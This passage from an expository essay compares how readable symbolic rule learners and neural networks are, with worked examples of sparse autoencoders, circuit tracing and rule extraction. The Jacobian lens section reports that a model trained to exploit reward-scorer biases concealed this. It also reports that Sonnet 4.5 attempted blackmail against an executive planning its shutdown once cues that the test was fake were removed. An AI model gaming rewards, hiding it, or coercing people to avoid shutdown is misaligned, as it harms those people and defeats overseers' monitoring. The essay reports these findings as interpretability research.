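These results compare models of the same size, and they describe the worst case for a computer rather than the effort a person would need. The tree for the eleven votes has 924 leaves, so a method that is fast relative to the tree's size may still take longer on the tree than a slow method takes on one neuron.

Even a very small tree can give a poor explanation. Here is an invented rule for a clinic:

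```
oxygen low?
  yes: admit
  no:  fever?
         no:  send home
         yes: over 65?
                yes: admit
                no:  send home
```

A 70-year-old patient has a fever and normal oxygen, and the clinic uses the tree to decide to admit her. If her path through the tree is read as an explanation, she was admitted because her oxygen was normal, she had a fever and she was over 65. But the oxygen condition is redundant, since the clinic would also have admitted her with low oxygen. A relative might ask why normal oxygen counted in favour of admission.

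One can find the mistake by dropping the oxygen condition and checking whether the remaining conditions allow a "send home" leaf. One of these leaves requires no fever and the other requires a patient of 65 or under, so neither fits her. Her fever and age are therefore a sufficient reason to admit her. Rearranging the tree does not solve the problem. If the tree tested for fever first, a patient with low oxygen and no fever would have "no fever" as an unnecessary condition on the path to admission.

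*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) shows that such redundancy is widespread and can occur even in the smallest possible tree for a task. It also gives a fast way to remove the redundancy, by testing conditions one at a time as above. This is consistent with the result of Barceló and colleagues, because an explanation from which no condition can be removed may still be longer than another that uses different conditions. A faithful path through a readable model may therefore still need a separate procedure before it makes a good explanation.

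### When neither model is small

In the discussion of Wentworth's *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, a commenter compared 5 unlabelled parameters with 5,000, and a trillion with a quadrillion. Both pairs differ by a factor of a thousand. If studying one parameter takes a minute, 5 parameters take five minutes and 5,000 take about two working weeks. A trillion would take almost two million years of nonstop study, and a quadrillion almost two billion. A thousandfold reduction can therefore make a small model quick to study, but it makes no practical difference for the large ones. The commenter expected symbolic models of the whole world to end up at that scale, with billions of unlabelled parts inferred from data, and suggested that a better title would have made the point that logical systems "can be giant inscrutable messes too".

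The symbolic model may not be a thousand times smaller. Another participant replied to that comment that they expected flexible probabilistic programs to need about as many parameters as neural networks. The programs would need far fewer only when people already understand the process well, as in a physics experiment, or when the data are so noisy that a simple model captures everything there is to learn.

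One researcher objected by pointing to large symbolic models that people already use, such as the Unity game engine and Pixar's RenderMan, which models how light forms an image. No one person may understand all of such a program, but the researcher considered these programs far more interpretable than learned neural models. An engineer can find the part that handles shadows, read it and change it. This is Shapiro's result on a much larger scale, and it has the same limitation. People designed these programs and divided them into parts as their understanding grew, and the researcher admitted that automatic methods for writing programs were only beginning to reproduce that ability.

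A related post, *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, argues that neural networks are hard to interpret because of the domain they learn from, not because they consist of matrices. It mentions small networks that researchers have reverse-engineered. If the post is right, any model that captured as much about language as a large neural network would be hard to read in any notation. The chess endgames suggest that the domain can't be the whole explanation, since the same domain yielded both an opaque tree and a readable set of trees that gave identical answers. But that domain had only 36 attributes, and a chess master helped, so it is a poor guide to how readable a model of everything people write about could be.

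### Where readable models are accurate enough

Many practical tasks are much smaller than that. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argues that people don't usually have to give up accuracy to get a readable model. For structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of patients' ages and test results, she argues that simple models often perform about as well as complicated ones.

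One of her examples concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. A learned list of three rules was about as accurate on data from Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. A defendant's lawyer can see at once that the list treats young men differently from young women, and can object. The example is less useful for comparing rules with neural networks, because commercial secrecy was the main reason COMPAS was opaque.

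Rudin argues more generally that a limited dataset usually allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy, and that if there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be readable. This seems plausible for noisy tables with a few dozen columns, and it is a good reason to look for a simple model before settling for an opaque one. It does not guarantee that a readable model exists, and Rudin accepts that finding one can take more computation and more expert knowledge.

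Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?*, found that tree-based methods did better than neural networks on medium-sized datasets. However, the best methods were ensembles that combine the outputs of many trees, often hundreds, which are also too large for people to read. Hollmann and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, then reported a neural network that outperformed such ensembles on tables of up to 10,000 rows. A short list of rules may still be accurate enough for many purposes, but neither paper is evidence that readable models are more accurate than the alternatives.

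ILP does best when the inputs are already symbols, the relations between them matter and the right program is short. Ai and colleagues describe an ILP system, MIGO, that learned Noughts and Crosses and Hexapawn, a small pawn game, from less training data than deep Q-learning, a neural method that learns by trial and error. It helped that MIGO's background knowledge already included the legal moves and a test for a finished game. Ai and colleagues also note that neural systems have beaten the strongest human players at Go but cannot explain what they have learned. For photographs and ordinary language, no rule learner working alone is comparable to large neural networks.

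Extending ILP methods does not always make the learned rules easier to read. An early ILP system for chess endgames limited each predicate's definition to about seven clauses, based on a theory of human short-term memory. *Learning Big Logical Rules by Joining Small Rules* (Hocquette, Niskanen et al., 2024) presents a system that builds large rules out of small ones and can learn a single rule with more than a hundred conditions. This allows it to solve harder problems, but a reader who wanted to know why such a rule applied would have to check every condition.

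## Finding features and circuits in large neural networks

A rule with a hundred conditions is tedious to read, but the reader can see where each condition begins and ends. Anyone who wants to read a trained neural network must first find its meaningful parts. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer trained networks, usually look for features and circuits rather than trying to turn a whole large network into rules. They hope to read enough of the network's knowledge to be useful. To the extent that this works, it weakens the case that knowledge has to be symbolic from the start to be readable.

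### Why single neurons mislead

Neurons, the network's individual units, are the obvious parts to start with. In language models, many neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation, *superposition*. A model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many neurons.

An invented example shows how this can work. Suppose a network has only two units, A and B, to record three features of a passage: that it is in French, that it is about tennis, and that it contains a date. The network can give each feature its own direction, with the three directions 120° apart:

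- French: (0.87, 0.5)
- tennis: (−0.87, 0.5)
- date: (0, −1)

The activations of A and B are the sum of the directions of the features present. To check for a feature, a later part of the network multiplies each activation by the matching number in that feature's direction, adds the two products, and treats a negative total as zero. For a passage in French, the check for French gives 0.87 × 0.87 + 0.5 × 0.5, or about 1. The check for tennis gives −0.5, which counts as zero.

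| Features present | Unit A | Unit B | French check | Tennis check | Date check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.87 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| tennis | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| date | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| French and tennis | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Unit B has the value 0.5 for both a French passage and a passage about tennis, so studying it alone would not show that the network can distinguish them. The directions do distinguish them, as long as few features are present at once. Two features weaken each other, and three cancel out. A network with thousands of units has room for a great many directions that barely interfere with each other, but then nobody can find them by inspection, unlike A minus B in the toy network for even numbers.

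### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that researchers train to find these directions. It works in four steps:

1. Researchers run the original model on a large amount of text and record the activations at one point inside it. Call one such set of activations x.
2. An encoder converts x into a list of feature strengths f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, none of them negative. This list is usually much longer than x.
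3. A decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds up the results to get x̂, a reconstruction of x.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and the directions to make the following loss as small as possible:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which charges λ for each unit of feature strength.

Without the penalty, the example above would have no definite answer. The activations (0, 1) could mean French and tennis at strength 1 each. But the three directions add up to zero, so French at 2, tennis at 2 and date at 1 reconstruct (0, 1) just as well. The penalty is 2λ for the first description and 5λ for the second, so training selects the first. That choice is correct only if few features tend to occur together. When all three are present at strength 1, the activations are (0, 0), and the description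 with the smallest penalty is that the passage has none of the features.

The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate how strong features are. If a feature's true strength is 1 and the autoencoder's estimate is f, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest when f is 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, the estimate would be 0.9. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues changed the design to reduce such side effects.

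The autoencoder's features come without labels, so researchers label each one by looking at the passages that activate it most strongly and the words it makes the model more likely to produce. A language model can draft the labels, although Ameisen and colleagues generally found human labels more reliable. Features that respond to or promote one particular word are the easiest to label. Features in the model's middle layers are more abstract and harder to label.

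These labels can be wrong in ways that the strongest examples don't reveal. Suppose one direction stands for sport and another, at right angles to it, for tennis. A passage about tennis contains both, which incurs a penalty of 2λ. The autoencoder can reduce this to 1.41λ by learning a single direction halfway between the two, because one feature at strength 1.41 then represents both. The feature for sport will now activate on football and swimming but stay at zero on tennis. A person who labelled it "sport" after seeing its strongest examples would have no reason to suspect the exception. Researchers call this feature absorption. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, a set of notes on a report by Google DeepMind, lists it among the known problems, along with features that seem interpretable but often fail to activate when they should.

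If a predicate is badly named, a reader can still check its definition. The closest thing a feature has to a definition is the encoder's weights, which are as hard to read as the network's own weights.

### From features to circuits

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, says that features describe a network's activations at one point "in isolation". A list of active features does not explain how the network used them, so researchers also look for circuits. The most developed method for finding circuits in large language models is circuit tracing, which Ameisen and colleagues introduced at Anthropic.

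A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information from one word to another, and multilayer perceptrons, which process the information at each word. Circuit tracing replaces the perceptrons with a *transcoder*, which is easier to interpret, to form a *replacement model*. Ameisen and colleagues train the transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to predict the perceptrons' outputs from a small number of active features. Its loss again combines the prediction error with a sparsity penalty.

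The replacement model is only an approximation. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add back whatever the transcoder got wrong and hold the attention patterns fixed, so that the output matches the original exactly. They then draw an *attribution graph*. Its nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. An arrow from feature s to feature t has the weight

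A = a × w

where a is the activation of s, and w is the strength of the connection from s to t. If s has an activation of 2 and the connection has a strength of 0.3, s contributes 0.6 to t. The contributions arriving at a feature add up to its total input, so the graph accounts for every feature's activity on that prompt.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A pruning program typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes, which reduces the behaviour explained by 20%, and the researchers group similar features by hand. The graph remains a hypothesis, because the replacement model could reach the same output in a different way from the original model. To test it, the researchers suppress a group of features in the original model and check whether the other features and the output change as the graph predicts.

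### How a language model adds 36 and 59

One of their worked cases is the prompt "calc: 36+59=", which Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, completes correctly with 95. The graph has separate routes for the size of the answer and its last digit:

1. Features on the two numbers record both their last digits, 6 and 9, and their rough sizes.
2. One route combines the last digits. A feature that responds to a 6 and a 9 promotes answers that end in 5.
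3. Other routes combine the rough sizes, leading to a feature for sums near 92.
4. A number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, and features for that answer activate near the end.

The results of the interventions mostly matched the graph. Suppressing the features for the last digit of either number disrupted the last-digit route and left the size route mostly intact. When the 6 was suppressed, the model confidently answered 98, as if it had kept the size and added 9 to itself. By the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 should have given 92, since 6 and 6 make 12, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into such details.

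They can also explain why the model needs an intermediate step for pairs of digits. A feature's input is a sum of contributions from each number, so its inputs for 1+4 and 2+3 must add up to the same total as its inputs for 1+3 and 2+4. If the feature is active for the first two sums, that total is positive, so the feature must also be active for 1+3 or 2+4. So no feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. This is a small proof about what the network can do, like those the clauses for even numbers allowed.

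Ameisen and colleagues describe the model's method of addition as several heuristics working together rather than "a coherent procedural program". Across all two-digit sums in a smaller, 18-layer model, they found 2,931 features prominent on the task. The one-line logical definition of addition would be a false account of how this model adds, and the heuristics would be more useful for predicting its mistakes.

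Addition is also one of the clearer cases. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the same method to a range of behaviours in Claude 3.5 Haiku and reported satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The largest transcoder for that model had 30 million features and a reconstruction error of 21.7%. For the 18-layer model, the error was about 11.5%, and the replacement model produced the same next word as the original on half of a set of test prompts, which excluded those that the model got wrong or that were very easy for it. Errors appear in the attribution graph as nodes with no incoming arrows, so a reader can't trace the reasoning back past them.

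### Reading the words a model is disposed to say

A sparse autoencoder leaves people to choose the labels. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, take the labels from the model's own vocabulary. Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts by measuring how a small change in the activations at some layer would change the model's final activations, at the current word and at later ones. They average this effect over a thousand prompts to get a single matrix J for each layer. To read a set of activations h, they compute

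scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into a score for each word in its vocabulary. The functions norm and softmax rescale the numbers so that the scores behave like probabilities. The few words with the highest scores are those that these activations would, on average, make the model more likely to say, now or later.

The lists often include words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lists from the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 included *spider*. When the researchers swapped the direction for *spider* with the one for *ant*, the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts with an unstated middle step, swaps like this produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the middle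 step took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer did. This suggests that the model used the middle step to work out the answer, and that the swaps didn't work only because the direction for a word like *spider* already contained some of the answer.

Some of these directions behave rather like symbols. In a logic program, any rule can take the constant *france* as an argument. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the direction for *France* with the one for *China* on prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the same swap changed each answer correctly. Over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 swaps succeeded, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for number words. They are much less reliable than replacing a constant in a logic program, which always has the expected effect.

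The readable part of the activations is also small, never accounting for more than 10% of their variance, a measure of how much they differ from one input to the next. Yet it strongly influenced the models' answers about themselves. The researchers asked a model to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. When they replaced the readable part of the concept's representation with that of another item, the new item appeared in the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the rest.

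The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced the model's internal representation of *Spanish* with that of *French*. When asked to name the language, the model said French, and when asked for an author who wrote in it, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The lens therefore shows some of what a model uses to answer questions and reason in several steps, but much of what it uses to produce ordinary text stays hidden.

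The most useful results for an inspector concern information that is missing from a model's output. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in the software that scored its answers, and to conceal this from users. Even at the start of its answer to "What is 17 times 23?", *reward* and *bias* were among the top 25 words. Neither word was on the list for a comparison model without this training. However, the researchers knew what to look for, and an inspector who did not might easily overlook two words in a list of 25.

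In another test, Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It made no attempt in 180 trials, and the lens showed words such as *fake* and *fictional*. When the researchers removed the directions for such words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 trials. This suggests that it had behaved well partly because it took the scenario to be fake, and reading its answers alone would have given a more reassuring picture.

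The lens produces a list of words without grammar. If it shows *spider*, *legs* and *eight*, the reader has to guess how they are related, whereas the logical fact legs(spider,8) states the relation. Concepts that take several words may appear in pieces or not at all. Roughly the first third of the layers gives nothing readable, and some lists from other layers make no sense. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a well-practised behaviour might bypass the readable part, as writing in Spanish did, so they do not consider the lens sufficient for monitoring a model.

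All these measurements come from Anthropic's researchers, working mostly on the company's own models. The paper did get some outside scrutiny before publication. Anthropic invited two neuroscientists to comment because the paper draws on their theory of consciousness. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) write that the paper was still changing that spring, partly in response to their questions. Their theory is a separate matter from whether the word lists are accurate. Lens readings for open models are available online, so others can test the method.

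### Comparing sparse autoencoders with simpler methods

If sparse autoencoders find the features a model uses, they should help with practical tasks. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2025 by trying to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts that differed from those in the training data. They compared autoencoder features with a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the activations with weights learned from labelled examples. The probe did better and required little compute. Partly because of this result, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

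Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful*. Across many datasets, classifiers built on autoencoder features did worse on average than ordinary logistic regression on the activations. Simple methods also did about as well at some other tasks where autoencoders had at first seemed better, such as exposing poor data and misleading correlations. The researchers recall in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* that they were "initially tricked by promising results" until they looked harder for a good alternative.

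A defender of autoencoders can reply that a probe only detects what someone has thought to look for. Nobody would have trained a probe to find out whether a medical model treats asthma as protective, but a person browsing the model's features might notice. Probes can also detect information that a model encodes but doesn't use, as Gurnee and colleagues point out. These are good reasons to want a method that doesn't start from labelled examples. However, Kantamneni and colleagues' results weaken the reply, because finding misleading correlations is something autoencoders were supposed to be good at. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that autoencoders may still be useful elsewhere, and neither study tested whether features help people understand a circuit.

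### Many explanations for one network

Even when an account of a circuit passes every test, other accounts may pass too. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such alternatives in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They searched it in two ways.

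First, they looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still gave the right answers after they had removed everything else. They found 85. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logical operation, such as "and" or "or". More than one operation can fit the same neuron perfectly. For example, if a neuron adds two inputs that are each 0 or 1, its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes "or" if any activation above 0.5 counts as true, but "and" if the cut-off is 1.5. On average, each circuit had about 536 interpretations, for a total of 45,543.

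Their second search started with two existing algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network that matched them. They tested each match by intervention. Changing a step of the algorithm and changing the corresponding activations had to give the same output every time. Both algorithms passed, in 159 different placements. So even perfect agreement under intervention, which is much better than circuit tracing achieves, did not identify a single explanation.

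The problem grew with network size. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't solve the problem either. Training a network on more tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, though the trend was no longer significant beyond four tasks. Large language models learn a huge variety of tasks, so they may have fewer alternative explanations than these toy networks, but nobody can search them exhaustively to find out. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a network somewhat larger than the toy ones, which told handwritten zeros from ones.

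Many of these explanations may be minor variations of one another, as the title of *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), a paper on how the choice of inputs and the level of detail affect circuit discovery, suggests. Two circuits that differ in one redundant neuron would be unlikely to mislead anyone. But explanations that disagree about whether a neuron computes "and" or "or" would lead readers to expect different behaviour.

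Méloux and colleagues mention a more pragmatic response, which is to accept any explanation that lets people predict and control the network. That seems reasonable where the explanation has been tested. But an inspector wants to know what the network will do with untested inputs, and two explanations that agree on every tested input can disagree on those. An ILP system may also find several programs that fit its examples, but it then runs one of them, and that program determines every later answer.

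### Comparison with a logic program

A logic program describes what happens on every input, whereas an attribution graph describes what a model does on one prompt. The graph for 36+59 is some evidence about how the model adds 47 and 12, but the reader would have to check whether it adds them the same way. Ameisen and colleagues looked for a more general account by studying the connections between features without reference to any prompt. Many of the strongest connections were meaningless because they joined features that are never active together. When they restricted the analysis to addition, most of the connections were interpretable, so a general account may be possible one narrow task at a time. For most of what a language model does, there is no logic program to compare it with.

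The graphs are also less faithful than a program, which runs as written. Ameisen and colleagues measured how well a graph predicted the effect of suppressing one feature on another, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. This is good evidence that the graphs describe something real, and much stronger evidence than a plausible story about a model's answer would provide. But the graphs don't show why attention moved information from one word to another, and the transcoder sometimes makes them clearer by leaving out detail. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with a separate transcoder for each layer showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers. The version Ameisen and colleagues prefer merges such chains into single features. This makes the graph much easier to read, but also inaccurate if the original model contains the chain.

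Both kinds of reader depend on labels. The words in a prompt are as firm a starting point as the named records behind a logic program, but people name the features inside the network by judging examples. In one graph about the basketball player Michael Jordan, the researchers put a feature in the group for his name because it helped to identify him on that prompt, even though it responds more strongly to the word "synergy". A reader who saw only the group's name would not know about the stronger response. The Jacobian lens is better in this respect, because its words come from a measured effect on the model's output and the swaps test whether they behave as named.

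Making a logic program readable takes work beforehand, as it did for Shapiro's chess trees, but afterwards anyone who knows the subject can read it. Circuit tracing requires a transcoder for each model, which takes a lot of compute to train, and a trained person must then interpret a graph that often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows even after pruning. Some of this work is easier with the tools Anthropic released with *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which let anyone draw such graphs for popular open models. The Jacobian lens needs much less compute, just one matrix multiplication per layer once someone has computed J, but it shows less about how the words are connected.

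The doctor who worries about asthma would notice the difference between a logic program and a neural network most when she finds no effect. If the logic program is short enough to search, she can look up every rule that mentions asthma, follow the predicates that depend on it, and establish that no other rule uses it. With a neural network, she could trace the predictions for a few patients and perhaps discover that asthma lowers the estimated risk. If asthma made no difference for those patients, she still wouldn't know whether it would for the next one.

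## Converting neural networks into rules or programs

If a short set of rules always gave the same answers as a neural network, a doctor could easily use the rules to check whether asthma ever affects the network's predictions. The argument for symbolic learning assumes that nobody can reliably produce such rules from a trained network.

Taken literally, that assumption is false. A computer can run a network with twenty yes-or-no inputs on all 1,048,576 combinations and write down a rule for each. The resulting text will match the network exactly but will be too long for anyone to read. In *Layerwise symbolic knowledge extraction from deep neural networks*, Odense (2019) relates several classes of neural network to logical systems and argues that the two approaches differ mainly in complexity. He accepts that the symbolic version of a network may be no easier to interpret than the network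 itself. The difficulty is finding text that is both accurate and short, which may not exist for some networks.

### From one neuron to a rule

An artificial neuron with yes-or-no inputs adds up the weights of the inputs that are on, and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold. Here are two invented neurons that recommend chest X-rays, both with a threshold of 3.5:

| Symptom | Weight in neuron 1 | Weight in neuron 2 |
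|---|---|---|
| Fever | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| Cough | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Breathlessness | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Headache | 0.2 | 1.0 |

To convert neuron 1 into a rule:

1. Group the weights that are nearly equal. Fever, cough and breathlessness all have weights of about 2.
2. Drop headache, because its weight is too small to change any answer.
3. Count how many symptoms from the group it takes to pass the threshold. One gives about 2 and two give about 4, so it takes two.

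The result is "recommend an X-ray if the patient has at least 2 of fever, cough and breathlessness". This is an M-of-N rule, which requires at least M of N conditions to hold. It matches neuron 1 on all 16 combinations of symptoms, because any two of the three large weights add up to at least 3.9, while any one of them plus the headache weight adds up to at most 2.3.

In 1993, Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik published a method for converting neural networks into M-of-N rules, which apply when at least M of N conditions are true. These rules suit neurons because they can express counting. A majority vote among eleven people is the single rule "at least 6 of 11", but it would take 462 ordinary if-then rules, one for each group of six.

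Neuron 2 has less tidy weights, but the same three steps give the same rule. This time the rule is wrong for one combination of symptoms. Fever and headache without the other two add up to 3.6, so the neuron recommends an X-ray, but the rule does not.

### What fidelity leaves out

The *fidelity* of a set of rules is the share of inputs on which it gives the same output as the network. If all 16 combinations are equally common, the rule's fidelity to neuron 2 is 15/16, or about 94%. If 5% of actual patients have only a fever and a headache, its fidelity is 95%, but its output differs from the neuron's for every one of those patients. Fidelity does not measure whether errors are concentrated in one group.

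For the doctor, that group might be patients with asthma. If 5% of a hospital's patients had asthma, rules that left out asthma could still have 95% fidelity.

Measuring the rules' accuracy doesn't solve this problem. If a network gives the right yes-or-no answer for 95% of patients, rules with 95% fidelity to it could be right for anywhere from 90% to 100% of patients. They would reach 100% if they differed from the network exactly where it was wrong, but then reading them wouldn't reveal any of its mistakes.

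Testing the network on more inputs can improve fidelity. Craven and Shavlik's algorithm, TREPAN, builds its decision tree from the network's outputs on made-up inputs as well as the training data, so it can examine combinations that few patients have. It doesn't use the network's weights. Because the tree describes the network's outputs and not how the network computes them, even perfect fidelity would not make it faithful.

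### Extracting rules layer by layer

Odense's method looks for an M-of-N rule to explain each hidden unit in terms of the layer below, with an adjustable penalty for complicated rules. Odense applied it to several deep networks, including image classifiers. The results varied with the data, network design and training method, but in general only the final layer had rules that were both simple and accurate.

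Even good rules for each unit may describe the whole network poorly, because errors in one layer pass to the next. Suppose a layer has 20 units, the rule for each is right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent. All 20 rules will be right on only 36% of inputs. Not every error changes the final answer, but errors have more chances to do so in a network with many layers.

As a compromise, Odense extracts rules only from the final layer. For a given class of image, the reader gets a rule about hidden units, along with pictures showing which parts of the input activated each unit. The rule is precise, but the reader has to judge from the pictures what its conditions mean.

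### Writing a program from a network

Conversion is easier if the network is as small as possible. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, presented MIPS, a system that trains a network on a task and automatically turns what it has learned into Python code. It uses recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and keep a memory, called the hidden state, of what they have read so far. MIPS works in five steps:

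1. It searches for the smallest network that performs the task perfectly.
2. It simplifies the weights. Many sets of weights produce the same answers, so MIPS converts them to a standard form and rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number.
3. It records the hidden states and groups those that lie close together.
4. It labels each group with bits or whole numbers, which turns the network into lookup tables.
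5. It looks for the simplest formulas that reproduce the tables and puts them into a standard Python loop.

In a network that adds binary numbers, 10,000 hidden states formed four tight clusters. MIPS could label these with two bits, one for the output digit and one for the carry. The table for the new carry has eight rows, one for each combination of the two digits and the old carry. An M-of-N rule can replace all eight rows: the new carry is 1 if at least two of those three bits are 1.

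Other networks store whole numbers that have been scaled and shifted. If the hidden states are 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, every gap between them is a multiple of 1.5. MIPS can therefore rewrite them as 1.5 × k + 0.2, where k is 1, 2, 4 or 5, and use k in the program.

Replacing a tight cluster of hidden states with a label loses almost no information. If the hidden states are spread out, there may be no suitable labels, and the method fails. Michaud and colleagues counted a task as solved only if the program was always right. MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, and GPT-4 Turbo, a language model shown examples of the same tasks, solved 30. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not, though current language models would probably do better than GPT-4 Turbo.

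MIPS did not find a correct program for the remaining 30 small networks, almost half of the total. The researchers had discarded every task that their networks could not learn perfectly, so these failures came from unreliable conversion, not poor learning.

One step of MIPS would also be hard to scale up. When the hidden states represent bits, MIPS tries every way of labeling the clusters and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. There are 24 ways for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four.

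When MIPS succeeds, however, the program's fidelity to the network no longer matters much, because people can discard the network and get their answers from the same program they read.

### Training a network whose weights belong to rules

MIPS has to infer what a network's weights mean. Evans and Grefenstette's differentiable ILP avoids this step by attaching every weight to readable rules before training starts.

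A person supplies a template that limits the form of the rules, and the system lists every clause that fits it. In one small example, the template allows 8 candidates for the first clause of a predicate and 58 for the second, which gives 464 possible pairs. The system assigns each pair a weight and uses the softmax function to convert the weights into probabilities.

The system then has to reason with all the candidates at once. It gives facts degrees of truth between 0 and 1, and multiplies them where a rule requires two things to be true. To see how this works, consider just two candidate definitions:

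```
grandparent(A,B) ← parent(A,C), parent(C,B)
grandparent(A,B) ← parent(B,C), parent(C,A)
```

Suppose parent(ann,bob) has a truth value of 0.9, parent(bob,cal) has 0.8, and all other parent facts have 0. For grandparent(ann,cal), the first definition gives 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and the second gives 0. If the two definitions have weights of 2 and 0, softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. The system's answer is the weighted average, 0.88 × 0.72 + 0.12 × 0, or about 0.63.

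If Ann is Cal's grandparent in the training data, the answer should be 1. Raising the first weight to 4 increases that definition's probability to 0.98 and the answer to 0.71. The answer is calculated from the weights by arithmetic, so gradient descent can find changes like this one. Over thousands of steps, training usually concentrates the probability on a few clauses. The system then prints every clause with a probability above 0.1.

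When the data contained no errors and training succeeded, all the probability ended up on one definition, so the printed program matched the trained system. The two can differ when training leaves the probability spread over several definitions. If one definition had a probability of 0.55 and five others had 0.09 each, the program would contain only the first, although the other five together had 45% of the influence on the system's answers.

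Success varied widely across the 20 small tasks that Evans and Grefenstette tried. Every run learned to recognise a node on a cycle in a graph, while 70% learned "uncle" and only 10% learned to recognise multiples of three. One successful run on that last task, trained on the numbers from 0 to 6, produced these rules:

```
target(X)  ← zero(X)
target(X)  ← target(Y), pred1(Y,X)
pred1(X,Y) ← succ(X,Z), pred2(Z,Y)
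pred2(X,Y) ← succ(X,Z), succ(Z,Y)
```

The program works for numbers of any size, but the paper explains pred1(X,Y) backwards, as meaning that X is three greater than Y. The definition counts up three from X to reach Y, so Y is the greater number. The error doesn't affect the program, but it is a striking one for experts to make about a single short rule, and it resembles the language models' confusion of "divisor" with "divisible".

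Some correct programs were also strange. One run had to decide whether the number in the left image was less than the number in the right image. It learned rules that build a "ladder" upwards from the left number and check whether the right number is on it. A more natural program defines "less than" directly.

### Noise and memory in differentiable ILP

To test whether differentiable ILP tolerates the mislabelled examples that defeat traditional ILP, Evans and Grefenstette deliberately moved some positive examples to the negative group and vice versa, then measured the squared error on correctly labelled test data. An error of 0.17 is what a system would get if it gave a confident but wrong answer 17% of the time. These are the results for three of the six tasks:

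| Training examples mislabelled | Less than | Predecessor | Son |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 10% | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.065 |
| 20% | 0.005 | 0.117 | 0.171 |
| 30% | 0.071 | 0.425 | 0.400 |

With 20% of the labels wrong, errors across all six tasks ranged from 0.005 to 0.171. The system tolerates some noise, though much less on some tasks than on others. These errors were measured on the trained mixture of clauses, and the printed programs might have done better or worse.

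The main drawback is memory. If there are P predicates and C individuals, there can be up to n = P × C² + 1 possible facts. For t steps of inference and K pairs of candidate clauses, the system has to store about

2 × n × t × K + 3 × n × C × K

numbers for each predicate it is learning. The example with 464 pairs has two predicates, four individuals and three steps, which comes to about 276,000 numbers. With a thousand individuals, the same problem would need about 2.8 trillion. For this reason Evans and Grefenstette tested only small datasets and allowed no predicate more than two arguments. They had first tried giving each clause its own weight, which takes much less memory, but that version got stuck on harder tasks.

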